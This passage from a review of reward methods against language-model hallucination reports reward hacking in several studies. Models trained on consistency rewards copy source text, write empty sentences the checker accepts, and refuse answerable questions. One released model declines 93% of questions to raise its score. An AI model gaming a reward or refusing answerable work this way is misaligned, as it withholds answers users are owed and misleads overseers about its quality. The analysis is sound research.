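| Writing reward only | 24.31 | 2.66 | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of the two | 3.73 | 0.90 | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08 | 1.02 | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Training on the support reward alone cut the creative writing score by more than 40%, while HARPO raised it. But the condition on the writing reward doesn't by itself explain HARPO's low rate on summaries. When Yu and colleagues kept it but mixed the two kinds of data at random, the rate was 4.09%, slightly worse than with simple averaging. On MultiHopRAG, HARPO and averaging differ by only three answers. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once, so such a small difference is weak evidence that one method is better.

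The fall from 3.29% to 1.02% on MultiHopRAG has a more serious problem, because the reward model used in training also judged the results. On human-labelled answers from RAGTruth, it caught only 65% of those with hallucinations. If it also caught 65% on MultiHopRAG and raised no false alarms, the 84 answers it flagged before training would imply about 129 with hallucinations. The 26 it flagged after training would imply 40 at the same detection rate, but there could still be 129 if the trained model had learned to make errors that the judge catches only 20% of the time.

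Yu and colleagues warn about this shared evaluator. Vectara's own checker could have provided a more independent score for the summaries. Training raised the reward model's scores, but how much it reduced unsupported answers is unknown.

### Support for each step of the reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, and a correct answer can follow from an unsupported chain. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters questions about news articles. A judge found 67% of its answers faithful to the article, but only 6% of its chains were free of unfaithful sentences. That share was still only 39% when just the steps that mattered most to the answer were counted. Rewarding the final answer would reinforce many of these unfaithful steps.

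To show that such steps do harm, Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on them. The model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of these questions. That figure overstates the usual risk, because for each example they kept only the one of five questions that caused the most errors.

FaithRL splits each chain of thought into sentences and uses HHEM to check them against the source. If the final answer is correct, each supported sentence gets a reward of 1 and each unsupported one gets −1. If the answer is wrong, the whole response gets a single reward based on that answer. FaithRL also cuts a chain at an unsupported sentence and has the model continue again from the supported part, which gives it a better and a worse continuation to compare. Across five datasets, the share of faithful answers rose from 66% to 80% and accuracy rose from 45% to 62%. Ordinary GRPO raised faithfulness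 to 77%, but accuracy fell to 39%. A language model judged the faithfulness of the answers, so this evaluation didn't depend on HHEM.

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, use the same name for a different method, which also rewards abstention when the documents lack the necessary evidence. They first measure how often the starting model is correct (x₀) and how often it hallucinates (y₀). A correct response, including a justified refusal, then earns y₀, an unnecessary refusal earns 0 and a hallucination earns −x₀. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected reward of

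p·y₀ − (1 − p)·x₀,

which is positive only if p exceeds x₀/(x₀ + y₀). For a model that starts with 60% correct and 30% hallucinated answers, the threshold is two thirds. This is the same kind of rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for grading, with the threshold set by the model's own record.

Gui and colleagues also give less credit to unsupported steps in a successful response, and a smaller penalty to supported steps in a failed one. Compared with earlier reinforcement-learning methods, their method reduced hallucinations by an average of 4.7 percentage points and raised correct answers by 1.6 points. Since correct answers also rose, refusing more questions can't fully explain the drop in hallucinations.

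### Consistency with outside evidence

For a question such as "Who is Leon Wildes?", there may be no source document to check the answer against. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, therefore used VeriScore to check claims against web search results during GRPO training. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per response, which was too slow for training, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

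Their reward has three parts. If VeriScore finds F supported claims among T claims in total, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μ·B.

The first term is close to claim precision, and the second rewards detail. The third is meant to keep responses relevant. In it, B is 1 if a language model prefers the response to the starting model's answer and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

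Chen and colleagues included the other two terms because a model could raise its precision by making fewer claims, or raise both precision and detail by changing the subject. In an early experiment, a model asked about Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and that few details of his work were available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

The next table shows how each term affected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's response over the starting model's.

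| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

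Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but the new answers' win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was only 43.5%. Adding the relevance term reduced the gain to 23.1 points and raised the win rate to 54.4%. Chen and colleagues' headline results come from this version, their main model, which has no separate reward for detail.

Rewarding precision alone didn't make answers less detailed. The 1 in the denominator may have helped, because an answer with a single supported claim scores only 1/2, while one with ten out of ten supported scores 10/11. The effect of the detail term is harder to explain. At λ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, so some of the large difference between those two rows may come from chance variation between training runs.

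The two rows with the highest precision also have the lowest win rates. According to Chen and colleagues, the model was adding general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. A factuality score can't detect this because the statements are supported. DPO on pairs selected using VeriScore had a similar problem, with a precision of 67.8%, nearly the same as the main model's, but a win rate of only 37.8%.

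Training and evaluation used different models to run VeriScore, and GPT-4o wasn't used in training. This makes the evaluation more independent than HARPO's, but both used VeriScore's method of extracting and checking claims. No people checked the claims, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the cost. The results are good evidence that the trained model makes more claims that VeriScore can verify, but they don't show whether it would stay within the contents of a document.

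### Agreement with oneself

Searching for evidence is slow, and some subjects have none to find, so one version of Tian and colleagues' FactTune uses the model's confidence instead. GPT-3.5 splits each biography or medical answer into claims and turns each claim into a question, which Llama-1-7B answers 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group with the same meaning. DPO then treats the response with the higher average score as the preferred one.

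The wording of the questions matters. Answers to "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could mix "cello" and "basketball", which would look like uncertainty about the instrument. Asking "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" avoids this.

Tian and colleagues compared the confidence version with ordinary fine-tuning and with the version that uses Wikipedia. Each cell shows the average numbers of correct and incorrect claims per response, in that order, as counted by FActScore.

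| Model and task | Fine-tuning | Confidence | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, biographies | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.3 / 2.1 | 17.1 / 2.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, medical answers | 11.8 / 6.8 | 11.4 / 4.8 | 12.5 / 3.5 |
| Llama-1-7B, biographies | 13.8 / 12.2 | 10.6 / 2.9 | 14.8 / 3.8 |
| Llama-1-7B, medical answers | 10.8 / 6.3 | 12.3 / 6.9 | 10.9 / 4.5 |

On biographies, the confidence version removed more than half of the incorrect claims, along with some correct ones. Results were weaker on medical answers, where Llama-1 made slightly more incorrect claims than before. The counts for this version are more independent than those for the Wikipedia version because FActScore didn't supply the labels, but the human evaluation covered only the Wikipedia version.

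The method assumes that a model is more likely to repeat a correct answer than an incorrect one. To see what happens when this fails, suppose a model has no article to read and must say when Harwick's pool opened. In nine of ten samples it says 1947, and in the other it gives the correct year, 1974. The next table shows the GRPO advantages that different rewards would produce.

| Reward | Nine answers of 1947 | One answer of 1974 |
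|---|---|---|
| Share of the samples that agree | +0.33 | −3.00 |
| Support from evidence giving 1974 | −0.33 | +3.00 |
| Support from evidence misprinting the year as 1947 | +0.33 | −3.00 |
| Support from a search that finds nothing | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding agreement pushes the model away from the only correct answer. If training continued until all ten samples said 1947, average agreement would rise from 0.82 to 1 and the self-consistency score would improve, even though the model had become more certain of a false date. A misprint in the evidence would also train the model toward a false date, but someone can find and correct a misprint, whereas nothing in the model's own answers would reveal the mistake.

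FactTune wouldn't push the model away from the correct date in this way, but its scores wouldn't distinguish that date from the false one either. A claim with either year leads to the same question, and the largest group of answers to it is 1947, so both claims would score about 0.9. Two responses that differed only in the year would score almost the same. The claim with the false date would also score higher than a true claim about which the model is less certain, so a response containing the false date could become the preferred one.

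Models do make such errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models trivia and science questions and looked for wrong answers that stayed the same in all 15 additional samples, a stricter condition than nine out of ten. As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew from a few billion parameters to about 70 billion, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Agreement therefore won't necessarily be a safer reward for larger models.

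Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. They measured how often the entropy was higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one, where guessing gives 0.5. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition of repeated errors, since the samples never disagree on them. The high scores show that agreement is still a useful signal for detecting other errors.

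Agreement between different models might be a better reward than agreement within one model. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error on a question, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Adding information from another model's internal states also improved the detection of repeated errors. However, Tan and colleagues tested detection and did not use it in training.

### Consistency with what the model already knows

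Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced KLCF in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. It aims to make a model state more of what it knows and less of what it doesn't. Wikipedia plays an important part in building the reward, although they describe the reward as coming entirely from the model's internal knowledge.

Before training, the starting model answers each question eight times. Another model splits the answers into claims, and a checker compares each claim with a copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and minor points, become a checklist of facts for that question. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a small truthfulness model, which estimates whether a new claim is true without looking anything up.

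During GRPO training, the main part of the reward combines three scores:

- Recall is the share of checklist facts that the response states correctly.
- Precision is the share stated correctly among the checklist facts that the response either states correctly or contradicts.
- Truthfulness is the average score that the truthfulness model gives to all claims in the response.

In the best version, the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If a response states six of ten checklist facts correctly, contradicts one, omits three and has an average truthfulness of 0.7, this part of the reward is

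0.25 × 6/10 + 0.25 × 6/7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.71.

Smaller terms of the reward cover general quality, length and format. Because the reward needs no search during training, it took about two seconds to compute in parallel, compared with more than ten for FActScore or VeriScore. Building the checklists and training the reward models took 20 hours beforehand.

For Qwen2.5-14B, Li and colleagues tried different weights. The table gives percentages, and the win rate is against the starting model. LongWiki and LongFact are sets of questions that need long answers.

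| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 66.1 | 43.5 | |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 67.8 | 42.4 | 95.0 |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2 | 68.1 | 55.2 | 94.6 |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6 | 36.9 | 72.4 | 36.8 |

Rewarding the truthfulness score alone gave the highest FActScore, but it cut recall nearly in half and made the answers worse overall. Rewarding both the truthfulness score and the checklist raised FActScore by 14.4 points and kept recall slightly above its original level. According to automatic scores, the combined reward therefore reduced the share of unsupported claims without making the model say less.

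Li and colleagues also tested a reward based on the model's own estimate of whether its claims were true. It raised FActScore to only 52.0%. On LongFact, recall fell from 61% to 23%, and the win rate was 9%. Intuitor, which rewards a model for being confident, started from a different version of the model. It raised FActScore from 48.7% to 52.7% and left recall on LongFact almost unchanged. Both results suggest that a model's confidence is somewhat related to whether its claims are true, but they give no reason to attribute KLCF's larger gain to confidence alone.

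The pool's date shows why Wikipedia matters. If the starting model gives the correct year, 1974, in one sample out of ten, there is a 57% chance that it appears at least once in eight samples. If Wikipedia gives the year, 1974 can go on the checklist and 1947 becomes an example of a false claim. If it doesn't, neither date enters the training data, and the truthfulness model has to judge the date using patterns learned from other claims. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the starting model's knowledge could reinforce its mistakes, but say that checking against Wikipedia reduces this risk. FActScore also uses Wikipedia, so it is least likely to reveal the mistakes that remain on subjects Wikipedia doesn't cover.

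## What models learn when the score becomes the target

Selecting a different output can raise a summariser's consistency score without any training. A summariser usually generates several candidate summaries and outputs the most probable one. As a baseline for CLIFF, Cao and Wang instead output the candidate with the highest FactCC score. They chose from six BART candidates on XSum and four on CNN/DailyMail, and from eight PEGASUS candidates on both.

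| Model and dataset | FactCC, before and after | QuestEval, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BART, XSum | 23.92 → 38.45 | 33.09 → 32.95 |
| PEGASUS, XSum | 25.48 → 41.90 | 32.50 → 32.42 |
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 49.07 → 49.84 | 50.94 → 51.02 |
| PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail | 44.44 → 61.04 | 50.21 → 50.15 |

In three of the four cases, FactCC scores rose by about 15 points or more, while QuestEval scores fell slightly. Cao and Wang read some of the chosen summaries and found that the method could pick ones that had peculiar words and scored highly on FactCC. They report no gain in factuality.

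The human judges did see a gain in consistency. For BART on XSum, they rated the chosen summary more consistent than the ordinary one in 23.7% of judgements and less consistent in 4.7%, with the rest ties. However, they rated it less informative in 12.3% of judgements and more informative in only 3.3%.

Cao and Wang don't say how many summaries they inspected or how often the odd wording appeared, which makes the two findings hard to reconcile completely. As with CLIFF, highlighting the errors in the ordinary summaries probably inflated the judges' preference for the alternatives. Still, choosing summaries by FactCC probably removed some errors. One ordinary summary says two football clubs "maintained their unbeaten starts to the season", although the article says only that they were unbeaten in their last nine and five matches. The summary chosen by FactCC drops that claim but keeps the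 name of a stadium the article never mentions.

The FactCC gain is a poor guide to how much the summaries improved. Summaries chosen using FactCC gained 14.5 FactCC points, and the judges' net preference for them was 19 points. CLIFF trained with low-confidence negatives gained only 1.6 FactCC points, but its net preference was 24 points. Each point of FactCC gain therefore corresponded to a much smaller gain in the judges' preference when FactCC was used to choose the summaries.

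With only six candidates, a model can't change its output much to raise its score. Training removes that limit, and copying is one of the easiest ways to score higher.

### Consistency and abstraction

A summary is extractive if it reuses the source's wording and abstractive if it rephrases it. Copying rarely introduces errors, because a source almost always supports its own sentences. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured how much consistency a summariser can gain from copying alone. They used two datasets, Gigaword, which pairs the first sentence of a news article with its headline, and WikiHow, which pairs paragraphs of instructions with one-sentence summaries. They divided each dataset into quarters by the share of each reference summary's words that came from the source, then trained a separate BART model on each quarter. Three people judged each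 model's summaries of 200 texts.

| Training data | Gigaword, words from source | Gigaword, judged faithful | WikiHow, words from source | WikiHow, judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most abstractive quarter | 50% | 72% | 81% | 68% |
| Second quarter | 61% | 80% | 85% | 76% |
| Third quarter | 74% | 87% | 88% | 80% |
| Most extractive quarter | 87% | 89% | 90% | 91% |

None of these models was trained specifically for consistency, yet those that copied most from the source were far more faithful than those that copied least. Scores from FactCC and two other checkers also rose as models copied more. Ladhak and colleagues therefore propose comparing any new method with a model that copies equally often.

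They applied this test to loss truncation, which drops the training examples that a model finds hardest to predict. On Gigaword, loss truncation raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%, but the share of words taken from the source also rose, from 76.1% to 79.6%. A straight line between the two nearest quarter models gives 87.8% faithfulness at that level of copying, so loss truncation did no better than training on more extractive references.

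Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from such methods comes from copying. Their Gigaword figures support a weaker conclusion. The ordinary model was 3.8 points below the line and loss truncation was 0.6 points below it, so by this measure extra copying explains less than one point of the gain.

They also used a checker to reduce copying. The original FactCC did not transfer well to these datasets, but they fine-tuned it on their human labels and had it judge the four models' summaries of each text. They then chose the most abstractive summary it accepted. On Gigaword, the share of summary words taken from the source fell to 64.6% and faithfulness rose slightly to 84.2%. Choosing summaries with a checker can therefore work, at least when the checker has been adapted to the task with human labels and the selection rule favours abstraction.

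Comparing models trained on different references leaves open whether the references themselves caused the differences. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, instead changed how much a single trained model copied. While the model generates a summary, their method multiplies its probability by

2^(−L²/h²)

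for each copied stretch of L words. With h = 2, a two-word copy halves the probability and a four-word copy divides it by 16. Using the inverse of this factor encourages copying instead.

Researchers measured abstractiveness, or how little a summary copies from its source, on a scale from 0 to 100. When they raised it from 9.7 to 70.8 for BART trained on CNN/DailyMail, the share of sentences that people judged consistent fell from 94.8% to 76.7%. For BART trained on XSum, raising it from 55.8 to 88.3 lowered the share from 53.7% to 40.7%. Copying doesn't explain the whole gap between the two models, because at an abstractiveness of 50 the trend lines still give 84.4% for the CNN/DailyMail model and 56.7% for the XSum model. XSum's unsupported references are a likely cause of the remaining gap.

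### How copying raises the reward

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of using the score as a reinforcement-learning reward. Their models answered questions from retrieved passages and were prompted to use their own words. The reward R is the share of sentences in an answer that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B classifies as supported.

A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words fall within exact matches of five or more words with the passages. Otherwise it counts as authored. Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored, and the checker accepts a share s_c of the copied ones and s_a of the authored ones. Then

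R = (n_c × s_c + n_a × s_a) / n.

With ρ = n_c/n as the copied share, this becomes

R = ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

If the checker accepts 85% of authored sentences and 97% of copied ones, a model that copies 40% of its sentences has a reward of

0.85 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.898.

Copying 80% of them raises the reward to

0.85 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.946,

although the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

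These rates are close to real ones. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. Human annotators of RAGTruth also found errors in 12.2% of sentences that models wrote themselves and 1.9% of copied ones, so the gap is not just a bias in the checker. Appending phrases such as "the document discusses" raises a score by exploiting a checker's flaws, but copying would raise it even if the checker were perfect.

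Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO, at first without a KL penalty. The table shows the results on ASQA. "Empty" sentences are authored sentences that the checker accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is the percentage of the reference short answers that appear in the model's answer.

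| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

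GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but the answers became much worse. They shrank to a fifth of their original length, contained far fewer of the correct short answers, and in 81% of cases had no authored sentence.

Llama-3.1-8B reached a reward of 99.8 in a different way. It copied almost nothing and often wrote "A film was made" or "A song was released". Its exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5.

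A consistency reward doesn't always have such extreme effects. Roit and colleagues' summariser copied only slightly more after training, perhaps because their reward included a KL penalty and because one-sentence news summaries leave less room for dropping sentences.

### Why penalties move the problem

In Pham and colleagues' experiment, the KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and emptier. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

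exp(R/β).

At β = 0.04, the value they used, an answer with a reward of 1 gains a factor of about 12 in probability relative to one with a reward of 0.9. The factor is the same whether the higher reward comes from better evidence, more copying or fewer sentences. A larger β would equally weaken the pressure towards shortcuts and the pressure to remove errors.

The copy penalty subtracts a multiple of the share of copied words from the reward. Pham and colleagues set its strength to the difference between s_c and s_a, so that on average a copied sentence earned no more than an authored one. With this penalty, Qwen3.5-9B copied much less but refused 64.5% of the questions. The average reward was still 92.0, so the checker must have accepted most of the refusals as supported. A model can safely earn the reward by stating that the passages don't contain the answer, because such a sentence copies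 nothing and makes no claim about the subject.

Many of these refusals were wrong. Across all models and datasets, a language model judge found that the passages at least partly answered the question in 47.2% of the refusals under the copy penalty. One question was about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. The passage says that the state doesn't tax California Lottery winnings, but Qwen3.5-4B replied that the passages did not contain the rate.

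DPO on pairs ranked by the same reward also increased copying. Even when Pham and colleagues used pairs in which both answers copied almost equally, the copied share of words rose from 38.8% to 44.9%.

Part of the difficulty is that GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole answer, so copied and empty sentences in a high-scoring answer become more likely along with the good ones. Among the sentences in the original models' answers whose likelihood GRPO would change, it would make 72.0% of the copied ones more likely, nearly the same share as for the authored, informative and supported ones (75.5%).

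### Credit for authored sentences

Pham and colleagues' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), rewards sentences separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- The model wrote it instead of copying it.
- It is informative, meaning that the checker does not accept it on the basis of the question alone.
- The checker gives it a probability p above 0.5 of having support in the passages.

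The credit is then

1 − ln p / ln 0.5.

This gives 0.26 at p = 0.6 and 0.85 at p = 0.9, so the model gains by writing sentences that the checker is more certain about. ASC calculates each sentence's advantage by comparing its credit with the credits of all sentences in the group of answers.

For the invented news item about Harwick's swimming pool, suppose the question is "Who proposed closing the pool?" and the model's answers contain these four sentences:

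| Sentence | Result of the tests | Credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea came from Ann Reid, a councillor | passes, with p = 0.9 | 0.85 | +1.73 |
| Councillor Ann Reid proposed the closure, and Councillor Tom Hale voted against it | copied | 0 | −0.58 |
| Someone proposed closing the pool | not informative | 0 | −0.58 |
| Tom Hale proposed closing the pool | unsupported | 0 | −0.58 |

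Because ASC removes the incentive to copy, it discourages the copied sentence as strongly as the false one, even though the copied sentence answers the question correctly.

Pham and colleagues tested ASC on four models from the Qwen and Llama families and five datasets, three of which they did not use for training. The table gives averages over the five datasets for Qwen3.5-9B. "Sentence reward" also compares sentences individually but rewards any sentence that the checker accepts.

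| Training | Authored sentences unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 31% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 0.2% |

Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, ASC lowered the error rate of authored sentences by a median of 38%. The other methods lowered it by 31% to 36%, so ASC's advantage on this measure alone is small. The methods differed more in how much the models still wrote. ASC increased the number of supported authored sentences per answer in every combination, by a median of 46%.

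Since ASC replaces some copied sentences with riskier authored ones, it could have made whole answers less consistent. Pham and colleagues tested for this with a checker they had not used in training. The unsupported share of all sentences, including copied ones, fell in 18 of the 20 combinations and did not rise significantly in the other two.

Each part of the method seems to matter. Without the copy test, Qwen3.5-9B copied 33% of its words, more than before training. Without the test for informative sentences, its error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. Giving every sentence the advantage calculated for its whole answer raised the error rate on four of the five datasets.

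The human evaluation is smaller but doesn't depend on a model's judgment. For each of 250 questions from ELI5, a dataset whose questions call for long explanations, annotators judged one authored sentence from the original Llama-3.1-8B and one from the version trained with ASC, without knowing which model had written which. They found 24.8% of the ASC model's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% of the original model's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01).

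That is a relative reduction of 25%. Measured with the language model judge, the reduction for the same model and dataset was 38%, from 27.9% to 17.4%. The two figures are not exactly comparable, since the annotators saw only one sentence per answer, but they suggest that the judge's scores may overstate the improvement somewhat. When annotators compared whole answers from ASC and the original models, they preferred ASC's in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, with the rest tied. The same comparison using two language model judges showed no clear preference.

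### Limits of the method

Pham and colleagues trained no model larger than nine billion parameters, and trained each model only once with each competing method. Larger models copy and refuse at different rates than smaller ones, so they might learn other shortcuts.

The copy test also measures only wording. If a model changes one word in every five, the sentence counts as authored despite almost no rephrasing. ASC doesn't seem to have encouraged this, since it produced fewer close copies than the original model in 17 of the 20 combinations. A stronger model, or one trained for longer, could still learn to do it.

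A more practical problem is that ASC gives no credit for declining to answer. The original models refused 575 times, and the judge found that the passages lacked the answer in 85.4% of those cases. The ASC models answered most of the questions that the original models had been right to refuse. When the judge compared ASC's response with the original refusal in 181 such cases, ASC won only 32.3% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Only 5.5% of ASC's authored sentences in these cases contained errors, so its responses were mostly supported but often did not answer the question. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a reward for justified refusals.

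ASC can also encourage a model to add supported details that the reader didn't ask for. On the California lottery question, the ASC model answered correctly but also explained how the lottery pays out its jackpots.

### When readers want the exact words

Copying is a fault in these experiments because the prompt asked for an answer in the model's own words. Some readers would prefer a quotation. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) reports a survey of 200 people, who preferred search engines to language models that didn't cite sources for high-stakes questions, partly because they could see where the information came from. They preferred language models for convenience and for answers suited to their needs.

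Worledge and colleagues had people evaluate seven systems, ranging from lists of extracts to freely written (abstractive) answers. The questions included web searches, requests for simpler language, multi-step reasoning problems, and medical advice. People found more abstractive answers up to 200% more useful, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and checking the citations took up to three times as long.

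A quotation is quicker to check than a paraphrase because the reader only has to make sure that the answer hasn't taken it out of context, and doesn't have to check whether rewording changed the meaning. Quotation is therefore better when a mistake would be serious and the reader intends to check the source, as with medical advice. It works poorly when the reader needs simpler language or a conclusion that no single passage states.

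Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, trained models to copy more so that the copied text would serve as its own evidence, especially in medicine, where a patient or doctor may not know enough to notice an unsupported claim. They used DPO to favour answers built largely from passages in the source. They then used FaithEval to test whether models follow passages that contradict common knowledge. Llama-3-8B reached 92.8% accuracy after training on only 365 examples, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method.

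That comparison doesn't show how much copying itself helped. Long and colleagues took 241 of their training examples from FaithEval, though they excluded these from the test. They also added correct answers to the preferred responses when they had them, and wrong answers to some of the rejected ones, so the model could have learned from the answers as well as from the copying. The competing method was more accurate on ConFiQA, by 88.9% to 83.6% on the simplest set of questions, but it had the advantage of training on that dataset.

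The quoted answers that Worledge and colleagues tested also differ from what GRPO taught Qwen3.5-9B to write because they put the borrowed words in quotation marks and cited each source, so readers knew what to check. Pham and colleagues note that an ordinary faithfulness reward already produces verbatim text for applications where it is useful. But the model trained on that reward alone lost more than a third of its exact-match score, so even a system meant to quote would need another reward for choosing passages that answer the question.

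## Whether published gains survive reproduction

Nearly all the evidence for these training methods comes from the researchers who invented them, and each group chose its own model, test questions and judge. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently tested five factuality methods. They first tried to repeat each published result, but could not fully reproduce any of the five. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the resulting models on the same questions, where none gave a substantial gain over the original model.

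### The five methods

One of the five is Chen and colleagues' GRPO method, which rewards claims that VeriScore can verify. Amatya and colleagues call it FactGRPO. The other four differ in what they reward and in how they treat refusals.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that a model hallucinates more after training on facts it doesn't know. For questions that call for facts, it therefore fine-tunes the model on its own answers, then applies DPO to pairs of whole answers ranked by their share of supported claims. The method gives no special credit for abstaining, though the trained model gives shorter answers about obscure people.

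*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels single responses as good or bad instead of pairing them. A response is good if its F1@100 is above 0.75. Each sentence also gets its own label, which is good only if the evidence supports every claim in the sentence. A refusal contains no claims, so its F1@100 is zero and it counts as bad.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO to train reasoning models on short questions. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. The model also earns up to one more point, depending on the share of facts in its chain of thought that a knowledge base supports. Without that extra point, answering earns more on average than refusing only if the model's chance of being right is above two thirds.

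*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples six answers to each question to estimate whether the model knows the answer and how much its answers vary. It adds this estimate to the prompt in words and rewards correct short answers, with a bonus or penalty that depends on the estimate. The evaluation credits the model for refusing questions it can't answer, but the bonus in the reward formula depends only on the question, so a refusal earns no more than a wrong answer.

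### Repeating the original experiments

Each row of this table compares a published result with the nearest equivalent in the reproduction. Arrows point from the comparison model's result to the trained model's.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | FActScore on biographies, ordinary alignment → FLAME | 42.3 → 47.9 | 51.6 → 54.2 |
| FLAME | Win rate against ordinary alignment | 51.2% | 37.7% |
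| FactAlign, released model | Change in F1@100 | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| FactAlign, retrained | Change in F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | Correct share of attempted questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH, without retrieval | Change in precision from reinforcement learning | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FLAME's reproduction was the most expensive, with four versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. The factuality gain was about half the published size. In both sets of results, FLAME's DPO stage slightly lowered the FActScore, so the gain comes from a better supervised stage and from DPO reducing factuality less than usual. The reproduction did not support the claim that FLAME preserves helpfulness, since the judge preferred its answers only 37.7% of the time. Lin and colleagues had released neither their code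 nor their reward models, and the original judge was no longer available, so the substitutes may have caused some of the difference.

The released FactAlign model has the clearest support of the five. It made fewer unsupported claims per response than the model it started from (12.0 versus 14.7) and slightly more supported ones. The gain also held when Amatya and colleagues checked claims against Wikipedia instead of the web.

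Their own attempt to train Gemma-2B with FactAlign failed, but they left out the general preference data that Huang and Chen mixed into the training. Huang and Chen also saw no gain without that data, with F1@100 going from 61.7 to 61.3. The failed run therefore agrees with that result and doesn't contradict their main one.

The main result, a rise in F1@100 from 61.7 to 86.5, came largely from doubling the number of claims per response, from 66.8 to 135.1. Precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. These averages imply that unsupported claims increased from about 15 to 28 per response, so the model got worse for a reader who mainly wants fewer false statements.

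KnowRL's published gain on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, comes from refusing to answer more often. For one of the two models that Ren and colleagues trained, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. Replacing a wrong answer with a refusal is an improvement, but the percentages imply that the model answered exactly five of 300 questions correctly both before and after training.

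On 500 SimpleQA questions, the released KnowRL model declined 93.0%, compared with 10.2% for the original model, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its score still rose because the score excludes refusals, and 2 correct out of 35 answered is a larger share than 9 out of 449.

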